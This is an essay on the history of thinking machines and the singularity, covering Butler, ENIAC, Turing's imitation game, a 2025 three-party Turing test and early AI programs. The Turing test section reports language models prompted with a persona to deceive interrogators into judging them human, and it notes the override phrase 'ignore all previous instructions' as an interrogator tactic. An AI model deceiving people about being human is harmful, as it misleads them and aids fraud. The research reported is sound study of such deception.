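# Thinking machines and the idea of a technological singularity

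## What "thinking machine" and "singularity" mean

A thinking machine is a machine that people describe as able to think. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast or strange that human affairs cannot go on as before, or that nobody can foresee them. The two ideas have separate histories. In the 1860s, writers worried about machines with minds, and by the 1950s mathematicians were discussing a singularity in technology without mentioning such machines. The British statistician I. J. Good connected the two ideas in 1965, when he argued that a machine cleverer than any person would design even cleverer machines. People who debate this argument often use the same words for different things, so it helps to define the terms first.

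### One machine that can imitate others

Most machines do one job, but a digital computer can do many. The reason goes back to 1936, when the British mathematician Alan Turing described a universal machine. Given a program and enough storage, this machine can imitate any other that moves in separate steps from one definite state to another, following fixed rules.

A computer can imitate another machine by treating a description of that machine as data. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A short table describes everything it does: a coin unlocks it if it is locked, a person pushing through locks it if it is unlocked, and anything else leaves it unchanged. A computer can store this table along with the current state. At each step it reads the input, finds the matching line in the table, follows it and updates the stored state. With a longer table, the same computer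 can imitate a lift, a telephone exchange or another computer.

The imitation may run much slower than the original. More importantly, universality does not tell us how to write the program, and nobody has shown that a brain is a step-by-step machine. Universality implies only that if any step-by-step machine can think, an ordinary computer can too, given the right program and enough storage and time. Much of the argument since the 1940s has therefore been about what programs can do.

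### From Butler to the "giant brains"

The worry that machines will succeed people is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Its writer was Samuel Butler, later a well-known English novelist, who applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. He traced a line of descent from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, and noted that animals and plants had changed slowly by comparison. He argued that people were creating their own successors. They kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and this power would one day do for machines what intellect had done for people. People would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The machines would treat people well, since they would still need people to feed, repair and breed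 them. Butler ended by demanding the destruction of every machine, though it is hard to tell how much of the letter he meant.

He also noticed that machines already helped to make machines. But he meant machinery that produces more machinery, "often after its own kind", with people controlling the breeding. Good's later argument depends on the stronger idea that machines can design better machines.

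Butler expanded the letter into the novel *Erewhon* (1872), and he recalled in a preface that it was the first part of the book he wrote. The novel contains a treatise, *The Book of the Machines*, whose imaginary author argues more carefully about consciousness. He notes that the earth was once a hot ball with nothing conscious on it, yet consciousness arose, so later machines could become conscious even if present ones are not. He answers the objection that machines act only mechanically by pointing to a plant that closes on flies but ignores raindrops, which also seems to act mechanically. If such action involves some consciousness, then the higher machines already have the beginnings of it, and if it involves none, then conscious people descended from unconscious things and conscious machines might descend from unconscious ones.

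This shows at most that conscious machines are possible. It gives no particular reason to expect them to develop from steam engines, which inherit and vary only through the people who build them. In any case, the imaginary author says he fears how rapidly machines are turning into something else, not any existing machine. He wants people to curb this change while they still can.

Butler does not use the phrase "thinking machine" in the letter or this chapter. The idea reached a mass audience in February 1946, when the US Army unveiled ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic computer in Philadelphia. At the press demonstration it added 5,000 numbers in one second, then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that would have taken 30 seconds to land. C. Dianne Martin, a computer scientist, wrote in 1993 about what she called the myth of the awesome thinking machine. In *ENIAC*, a paper that draws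 on that study, Martin (1995) examined 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947, mostly by their headlines. One Philadelphia headline read "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein". Other newspapers called the machine a robot, a wizard and a mathematical Frankenstein.

Some experts objected to descriptions of ENIAC as a brain. John Mauchly, one of its two inventors, told a high school student that a calculating machine could do arithmetic but not algebra, and that a person must first work out which arithmetic it should do. The British physicist D. R. Hartree complained to the editor of the London *Times* after it reported his sober *Nature* article on ENIAC under the heading "An Electronic Brain". According to Martin, the press kept using such descriptions despite the objections.

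Martin holds that these headlines shaped public attitudes for decades, citing surveys from 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991 in which a significant number of people still saw computers as awesome thinking machines. Her evidence doesn't fully support this claim, because she studied what newspapers printed and had no measure of what readers in 1946 made of it. The belief might have lasted because of the headlines, or because people readily credit thought to anything that calculates faster than they can. Films may also have influenced people by 1963. In the 1957 film *Desk Set*, which Penn State cites in an account of early hostility to computers, a computer fires a television network's whole research department and then the head of the network.

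Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance actuary, titled his 1949 book *Giant Brains or Machines That Think*, but in the preface he claimed only that the new machines came closer to "a brain that thinks" than anything built before 1940. In the opening chapter he asks whether machines can think, and he follows it with the design of a very simple machine that he promises will think. Researchers in artificial intelligence, a field named in a mid-1950s proposal, inherited the image of the thinking machine. *Imagining the thinking machine* (2021) describes it as a cultural myth that developed alongside the field between the 1950s and the early 1970s.

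### Three senses of thinking

"Thinking" has at least three senses here, and a machine may think in only some of them. So Mauchly and the headline writers could have agreed on every fact about ENIAC and still disagreed about whether it thought.

Thinking as performance means doing what we would call thinking in a person, whatever goes on inside. Turing's imitation game applies this standard by testing whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation. Chess is another example. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and a person who did that would certainly have been thinking. But judging from outside can mislead. *Thinking Machines*, in *Distillations* magazine, reports that Kasparov was shaken by an odd move in the first game, which looked to him like either human cheating or real ingenuity. One of the engineers later explained that the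 program had failed to settle on a best move and had produced one at random.

Under the process view of thinking, a machine thinks if it carries out the right kind of information processing. An early version of this view required very little. According to a history column in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer did not have to compose a sonnet or win at chess to count as a thinking machine. If brains and telephone switches both obeyed Boolean algebra, the logic of true and false joined by "and", "or" and "not", then the switching in a computer was fundamentally the same as the switching in a brain, though less complex. By this standard, ENIAC was thinking when it added. A stricter version might exclude even the chess computer Deep Blue, because it examined some 200 million possible moves a second, which is unlike anything a human player does.

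In the most demanding sense of thinking, a machine thinks only if it understands meanings or has experience, beyond producing the right outputs. The standard example comes from the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a person locked in a room with a rule book for matching Chinese phrases to Chinese replies. People outside believe they are conversing with someone who knows Chinese, but the person inside understands none of it. Searle held that a computer is always in that position.

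### Where the word "singularity" comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in an obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He wrote that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

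Later writers have relied heavily on this sentence, which is Ulam's paraphrase, written after von Neumann's death. It is unclear from the sentence which of the two men chose the word. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it approaches no limit, not even infinity. That fits the idea of an unforeseeable future fairly well, but Ulam does not explain whether he intended the mathematical meaning.

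Ulam's sentence mentions accelerating technology but not thinking machines. This wasn't because von Neumann lacked interest in machines, since Ulam describes elsewhere in the obituary his work on the theory of automata in his last years. Von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) raised a different worry, arguing that the industrial revolution had so far been safe because it always had more territory to spread into, and that this room was running out.

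### Three meanings of "singularity"

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered several theories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, distinguished three of them in a post for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). For each he gave a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

| Meaning | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates, according to Yudkowsky |
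|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so we can date new technologies, AI included, with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Limit on foresight (Yudkowsky's "event horizon") | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Knowing what a superhuman mind would do takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
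| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges until it meets physical limits | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims mostly cannot all be true. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. A believer in the strong limit on foresight must object that nobody can make such a forecast. A believer in the strong intelligence explosion must object that the predicted progress is far too slow, because minds running at the speed of transistors would do the research.

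The strong claim about an explosion depends entirely on each improvement leading, on average, to more than one other. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement produces an expected total of ten, counting itself, and the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the expected number grows with every round until something outside the process stops it. The same is true of a nuclear chain reaction, but that comparison doesn't establish whether the real number is above or below one.

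Yudkowsky favored one of the views he was classifying, but his distinctions do not depend on that preference. His history is less reliable. He credits Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, with coining the word "singularity", but Ulam had used it in his 1958 obituary of John von Neumann, 25 years before Vinge's magazine article. Vinge tied the word to minds greater than our own.

The confusion continues. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that we are now in the singularity, and described it as part of one exponential curve without a single tipping point. He was claiming that change is accelerating, but anyone who takes "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion will think he claimed much more.

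### Outcome, process and mechanism

Some writers use "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" as two names for one event, as the EA Forum's entry *Intelligence explosion* does. By contrast, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) treats the singularity as the outcome, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads to it, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives the process.

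Recursive self-improvement, an intelligence explosion and a singularity are worth distinguishing because one can occur without another. Recursive self-improvement produces no explosion if each round brings a smaller gain than the one before. An intelligence explosion might produce no singularity if factories, laws and slow experiments keep the rest of life changing at its old pace. A singularity of the kind Ulam described could also come from ordinary technology, without any machine improving itself.

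"Recursive self-improvement" has a narrow and a wide sense. Zhang and colleagues use it only for a system that improves its own ability to improve, rather than its score on some task. In the wide sense, it means any repeated cycle in which AI systems help build more capable successors, whether or not people take part. The wide sense fits the present situation better, since people still run the laboratories.

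### The machines in question today

Most of the AI systems in the current debate are built around a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and calculates what text is likely to come next. Training adjusts those numbers, using a vast quantity of examples or practice problems, until the model's output improves by some measure. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through intermediate steps before answering. An AI agent is a system in which a model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or searching the web, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems with one another and sometimes with people.

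## Turing's view that thinking should be judged by performance

Alan Turing made the best-known case for judging thinking by performance, fourteen years after he described the universal machine. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether a machine could do well in a game of written conversation. He called it the imitation game, and later writers call it the Turing test. Much of the paper consists of replies to objections, and Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his own view.

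### How the game works

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was hopeless as it stood. To answer it we would have to define "machine" and "think", and if we took the definitions from ordinary usage, an opinion poll could settle the matter, which he found absurd. He wanted a closely related question with a clearer meaning.

Turing first describes the game with three people. A man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator in another knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator exchanges typed questions and answers with them, then says which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong identification, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. Typing that she is the woman helps little, since the man can type the same thing. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly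 as often as before. Later in the paper he replaces the woman with a man. In most modern versions, sex plays no part, and a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are the person.

Turing's original standard is a comparison between two games, with no fixed pass mark. The figures often quoted as a pass mark, 30 per cent after five minutes, come from a separate forecast he made, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out.

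Typing makes the test fairer because it separates intellectual abilities from physical ones. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Questions and answers can also cover almost any subject. His examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds before answering the sum, and the answer is wrong by 100. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he argues later that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. He also suggested a "telepathy-proof room", since he believed the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming.

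The imitation game is unfair to machines in one way. A man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because he is slow at arithmetic, and a machine might similarly fail to pass for a man because it thinks differently. Turing called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble us if some machine does play well. On this reading, success in the game is evidence of thinking, while failure is only weak evidence against it.

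### His two forecasts

Turing predicted that by around 2000, people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits (125 megabytes) to play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He based the storage figure on others' estimates of the brain's capacity, which ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favored the low end and thought that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small fraction of that capacity.

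Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This forecast could be right and the other wrong, or the reverse, because people might start to talk this way before any machine played the imitation game well, or refuse to after many had.

The early programs were nowhere near good enough. ELIZA (1966) played a psychotherapist, and PARRY (1972) played a patient with schizophrenia. Both relied on matching patterns in the other person's words and filling in templates. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) recounts the history of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which programs tried to fool a panel of judges. The organizers reserved the grand prize for a program that passed robustly. They never awarded it, and the contest ended in 2020.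 Passing robustly is harder than fooling 30 per cent of average interrogators, so the contest did not directly test Turing's forecast.

### Gödel's theorem and the continuous brain

One objection Turing answered comes from mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any sufficiently powerful logical system, unless it is inconsistent, contains statements that can't be proved or disproved within the system. Turing preferred to discuss a related result of his own, because it concerns machines directly. Suppose a computer M, with unlimited storage, answers yes-or-no questions. An engineer can design a machine D that contains a copy of M and uses it to work out M's answer to the question "Will D ever answer yes?" If M's answer is yes, D never answers yes, and if M's answer is no, D answers yes. So M either gets this question wrong or never answers it. People who use this result to argue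 against thinking machines say that the human mind has no such limit.

Turing replied that the objectors had only stated that human minds escape the limit, "without any sort of proof". He added that a person who defeats M has defeated only one machine, and that a different machine might answer the question about D correctly. Nobody can defeat all machines at once. The first reply blocks the objection, though it doesn't establish that human minds share the limit. The result hardly matters in the game itself, because the interrogator would need a full description of the machine to write the question, and most human witnesses could not answer it either.

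Another objection is that the nervous system works continuously, while a digital computer moves in steps. Turing agreed that the two differ, but he denied that an interrogator could take advantage of the difference. He gave the example of the differential analyser, a calculating machine that works continuously. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print when asked for the value of pi. But it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable odds, and the interrogator would struggle to tell the two machines apart. This is a good reply if we only want to imitate a brain's conversation, but it leaves open whether a computer could reproduce a brain exactly.

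Two further objections are Ada Lovelace's, that machines originate nothing, and Geoffrey Jefferson's, that they feel nothing. Both concern what produces a performance more than the performance itself.

### The child machine

Turing thought the main difficulty would be writing the program. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working at that rate might finish in fifty years if they threw nothing away. As a quicker way, he suggested simulating a child's mind and then educating it, instead of simulating an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the starting program would be fairly easy to write.

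An experimenter would write a child program, teach it, see how well it learned, then change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because mutations are random, while an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it.

Turing proposed teaching the machine with rewards and punishments. It would become more likely to repeat whatever came just before a reward and less likely to repeat whatever came just before a punishment. Because each of these signals carries so little information, the machine would also need to take instruction in some language. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

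Much of this resembles how developers now make large language models. They write a fairly short program, and training supplies nearly everything else. Turing also expected that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the machine, as developers often are with these models. However, he assumed that a machine would need about as much schooling as a child, while language models train on far more text than any child could read.

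The paper also hints at a machine that improves itself. Turing wrote that a machine might help to make up its own programs and predict the effect of changes to its own structure, and he expected this in the near future. He also compared minds to atomic piles. He thought most minds produce on average less than one new idea for each idea they receive, while a few produce a whole theory, and he asked whether anyone could make a machine "supercritical" in this sense. He didn't claim to have an answer. The chain reaction he described ran through the ideas in a single mind, not through generations of machines.

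### Block's table and French's cereal

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass the test without any intelligence of its own. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had published a similar idea in 1956. In Block's version, programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour, and the machine stores them in a table. Each time the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Its conversation is as good as a person's, but the programmers did all the thinking. Block concluded that whether something is intelligent depends on how it produces its behavior, not only on the behavior itself.

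Nobody could build Block's table. If the interrogator types only 100 words, and on average only ten different words could sensibly come next at each point, there are 10^100 possible sequences, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Block can accept this because he was arguing against the claim that intelligence simply *is* the ability to converse sensibly, and a single imaginary counterexample is enough to refute that claim. The counterexample is much weaker against the claim that passing is good evidence of intelligence. Turing's forecast also included a storage limit of 10^9 binary digits, which is too small for such a table. A machine that converses well within that limit must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations, though it might still be combining smaller stored pieces in ways that we would not call thinking.

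Robert French, a cognitive scientist, objected in 1990 that the game tests for human peculiarities. An interrogator could first ask a sample of ordinary people how well some invented word would suit a new breakfast cereal, and then ask both witnesses the same question. People's answers depend on countless associations they pick up by living in a human body and a human culture. French thought such questions would always expose a machine that had not lived that kind of life. On his view, the test detects human intelligence and would miss any other kind, much as a helicopter would fail a test of flight modelled on seagulls.

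Turing had already accepted half of French's argument, that a thinking machine might lose the imitation game. The other half, that only something that has lived a human life could win, is a prediction about machines, and experiments can now provide evidence for or against it.

### The 2025 experiment

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report an experiment whose main results they released in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator held two text conversations side by side for up to five minutes, one with a person and one with an AI system, and then had to say which witness was human. Jones and Bergen analyzed 1,023 games, with a median of eight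 messages each.

The AI witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and a version of ELIZA. The basic prompt told a language model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background information. The persona prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

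| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators do no better than chance, so the machine wins about half of its games. GPT-4.5 with the persona clearly passed in both groups. The case for LLaMa is weaker because its 45 per cent among undergraduates comes from only 108 games, a result consistent with chance but also with a true rate of 40 per cent. The 50 per cent threshold is also not quite Turing's own standard, which would require a comparison with the man-and-woman game.

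GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, however, reached the success rate Turing forecast even without the persona, as both won more than 30 per cent of their games overall. He expected this about 25 years too early and greatly underestimated the storage required. LLaMa has 405 billion adjustable numbers, so it would need 400 times the storage he allowed even if each number took only one binary digit.

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games. If they had been unable to tell the witnesses apart, they would have chosen it half the time. They did detect a difference between GPT-4.5 and the real people, but mistook it for a sign that the machine was human, so reversing their verdicts would have given the right answer in almost three games out of four.

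The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the model's abilities. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better in either group than ELIZA, a pattern-matching program from the 1960s. Few people would say the two are about equally intelligent, so the test was a poor measure of intelligence in this experiment. This supports French's suspicion about what the game rewards. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned a witness's style of writing (27 per cent) or how the conversation flowed (23 per cent), and only rarely knowledge or reasoning.

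His prediction that a machine would need to have lived a human life was less accurate. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies, perhaps because models train on so much human writing about those experiences. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried either, and most made small talk. These strategies fall short of the cereal test, which requires the interrogator to collect other people's answers beforehand, and a determined expert might still catch these models with it.

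### Longer games and other judges

Five minutes is a short time, and earlier tests were often even easier for the machine. *Who are you?* describes a public game in which over 1.5 million players chatted with one partner for two minutes, then guessed whether it was a person. They were right in 60 per cent of the games against a bot. In a two-party test like this, the interrogator has no human to compare the machine with. Partly for this reason, Jones and Bergen expect a three-party test to be harder for the machine. They note that interrogators in earlier three-party tests detected older language models more than 90 per cent of the time.

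To find out whether more time would help, Jones and Bergen ran a third study with 205 new participants and 396 games, each lasting 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they tested the newer GPT-5 alongside LLaMa. They report that three systems reached a pass rate of at least 50 per cent, and since only two did so in the five-minute games, GPT-5 must be the third. Extra time alone did not let ordinary interrogators detect it. But because the model changed along with the time limit, we can't tell how much the extra ten minutes helped by comparing this result with GPT-4.5's. In the five-minute studies, interrogators who took longer over LLaMa identified it more often. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which people judged whole group discussions, found no significant effect of length.

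A better judge seems to improve detection more than a longer game does. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave automatic judges 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute studies. The original interrogators had been right in 54.6 per cent of these games. GPTZero, a commercial program that looks for statistical traces of machine-written text, was right in 89.4 per cent, and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 in 77.9 per cent. The persona fooled Opus almost as badly as it fooled people, cutting Opus's accuracy from 96 to 59 per cent, while GPTZero's hardly changed. But GPTZero did little better than chance against ELIZA, which Opus recognized every time. The two best language models in the comparison are newer than the ones they were judging, and may have been trained on text from them.

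The conversations contained enough information to identify the machine, but most people missed that information. Passing the test shows that a system can stand in for a person in a short text conversation with an ordinary judge. This matters in practice, especially for fraud, and it rules out some old claims about what a machine could never say. It does not show that the system would fool an expert or a detector, or that it could do a person's job for a week, and it does not help settle the dispute about whether machines understand.

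### A broader test of performance

Someone who accepts all this can still judge thinking by performance, but conclude that we should look at much more of it. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing test experiment) and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, took this view in a 2026 comment in *Nature*. They argued that current language models already have general intelligence at the human level, which is one meaning of "artificial general intelligence", or AGI.

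Erika Johnson, writing for their university, explains that they define general intelligence as both breadth of ability across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within them. They set out three levels of evidence. The lowest, roughly that of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They say that the best models have reached the first two levels, and that insisting on the third would be unfair because hardly any human reaches it.

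They argue largely by rejecting requirements that we don't apply to people. People have false memories, so making things up shouldn't disqualify a model. Nor should lacking a body, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Models also don't need to know everything or be able to do every cognitive task, because no person meets that standard. They conclude that if we credit individual humans with general intelligence, we should credit current models with it too.

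Turing's second forecast implied that by now one could say this sort of thing without expecting to be contradicted, but *Nature* published at least two replies disputing it. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of one reply, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse the four of changing the definition of AGI. They argue that the term originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including new ones, and that high scores on known tests are weak evidence of this, particularly when developers train models for those tests. They add that very different processes can produce the same output. In one study they cite, language models often classified news sources as people did, but gave confident verdicts in cases where people held back for lack of evidence.

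That study is their best evidence, because it identifies a difference that matters in practice. A judge who ignores uncertainty will go wrong in cases the test didn't include. But a broader test could measure this difference in performance, so it counts against the claim that models have reached the human level, not against judging by performance. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also list weaknesses of the models of early 2026, such as trouble with long chains of reasoning and dependence on people to set up tasks and correct mistakes. Newer models may not share these weaknesses, so this part of their argument needs rechecking with each generation.

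Some of the disagreement is about terminology. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the four for moving from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence" as though they were the same. A model might well have general intelligence, in the sense of being good at many kinds of task, but lack the robustness that Quattrociocchi and colleagues require for Artificial General Intelligence.

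The other reply rejects performance as the standard. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues against comparing people and language models by their outputs as if both were black boxes. We don't fully understand how human minds work, and our concept of intelligence comes from them. But we built the models, and we know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. He says this explains their behavior, so we don't need to add intelligence to the explanation. Establishing AGI would require showing behavior that this mechanism couldn't fully explain.

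That condition excludes thinking machines by definition, because everything a computer does follows from its mechanism, yet Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle. His explanation also accounts for less than it seems to. We can know that a model predicts text without knowing why it solves one problem and fails at another, just as we can know that neurons fire without knowing how a person plays chess. Leon Bergen makes a related point in Johnson's account, saying that researchers still lack a detailed explanation of how the models' abilities emerged.

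## The early AI view that thinking is information processing

The founders of artificial intelligence cared much more than Turing did about what goes on inside a machine. They took the process view of thinking and argued for it mostly by writing programs and comparing them with people.

### The Dartmouth proposal

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories proposed that ten men study artificial intelligence for two months the following summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The study would rest on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle "be so precisely described that a machine can be ...".

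"Simulate" is a cautious word, since a simulated storm produces no actual rain. The proposers did not claim that a machine simulating thought would really be thinking, but they did suggest that much human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. If that is right, a machine following the same rules would be doing much of what people do when they think.

The proposal lists seven topics, including language, networks of artificial neurons, and randomness as a source of creativity. The fifth, self-improvement, takes up only three sentences. McCarthy and colleagues wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, that some schemes for this already existed, and that people could probably study the question abstractly as well. They did not suggest that each improvement would speed up the next, which is the main step in the argument Good made ten years later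 about machines designing better machines.

### The Logic Theorist

By 1956, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had a program, the Logic Theorist, that looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Newell and Simon (1956), in *The Logic Theory Machine*, relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but can fail, because generating every possible proof in order until the program reached the right one would take far too long. They chose heuristics like those they had observed in people.

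The program worked backwards from the theorem. It first tried to turn something already known into the theorem by substitution. For example, the theorem "if p implies not-p, then not-p" can be proved from the axiom "if A or A, then A". Replacing A with not-p gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" is another way of writing "p implies not-p", and the proof is finished.

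If substitution failed, the program could look for a known theorem of the form "A implies B", where B was the theorem it needed, and then try to prove A. It could also prove "A implies C" by finding a B such that A implies B and B implies C. Each attempt replaced the original problem with a new one that might be easier.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* records that the program found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, its inventors wrote an article about the proof and listed the program as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected it. A neater proof of such an elementary theorem mattered little to logicians, but it mattered more to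 the argument about thinking machines because nobody had put that proof into the program.

### Reducing the difference

To support a claim about how people think, Newell, Shaw and Simon had to show not only that their program could prove theorems but that it did so the way people do. They set this standard in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958). They wanted a theory that would predict how well someone does a task and also identify the processes and mechanisms the person uses.

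They began their next program, the General Problem Solver, in 1957 and intended it as such a theory. They compared its steps with what students said while solving logic problems aloud. Its main method was means-ends analysis, which the chapter *Allen Newell* in *This Could Be Important* describes as "Here's my goal; what's the best way to reach it?"

The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle the program could solve, illustrates the method. A small, a medium and a large disc are stacked on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move all three to peg C, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

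1. The program compares the present state with the goal and picks the most serious difference, which is that the large disc is on A and should be on C. Moving it would remove the difference, but two discs are on top of it.
2. The program therefore sets a subgoal of moving the medium disc to B. The small disc blocks this, so the next subgoal is to move the small disc to C. Nothing prevents that move, so the program makes it, then moves the medium disc to B.
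3. The small disc now occupies C. The program moves it to B, on top of the medium disc, and moves the large disc to C.
4. The most serious remaining difference is that the medium disc is on B. The program moves the small disc to A, the medium disc to C and the small disc to C.

This takes seven moves, the fewest possible. The program found the sequence itself, but people had done much of the thinking beforehand by supplying the permitted moves, the possible differences, their order of importance and a table of which moves reduce which differences.

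According to a history on the Taylor & Francis site, the General Problem Solver did not scale up to harder problems because the number of possibilities exploded. With ten choices at each step, a solution of twenty steps is one of 10^20 sequences. Comparing the current state with the goal greatly narrows the search in the Tower of Hanoi, where the differences have a natural order, but it helps much less when removing one difference brings back another.

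### Four forecasts for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Simon addressed a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. The printed speech, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), includes the boldest statement of the early view: "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". Simon and Newell predicted that the range of problems machines could handle would grow rapidly until it matched that of the human mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) remarks on how much such well-informed people expected within about ten years.

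They made four forecasts for that period. The first was that a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. This more or less came true thirty years late, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, though in a special match and not for the official title. The IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon* explains that Simon's own chess programs imitated a person's highly selective search, while the stronger programs relied on massive computing power. Deep Blue also won through computing power, so its victory was no evidence for Simon's theory of how thinking works.

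The second forecast was that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colors are enough for any map, but they devised the strategy and the machine checked the cases. A better candidate came in 1996, when a program by William McCune settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question open since the 1930s. People had posed the question, so one could still object that the program did not discover the theorem. Language models have since proved further open results, and it is now hard to deny that the forecast has come true in substance.

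They also expected a computer to write music that critics would credit with considerable aesthetic value. A computer had composed a string quartet, the *Illiac Suite*, before Simon gave the speech, but few critics admired it. The best early case is probably David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence, which recombined patterns from existing composers. In a 1997 test at the University of Oregon, an audience mistook one of its Bach imitations for Bach's own work. That is weaker evidence than a judgment by critics, so there is no clear date when this prediction came true.

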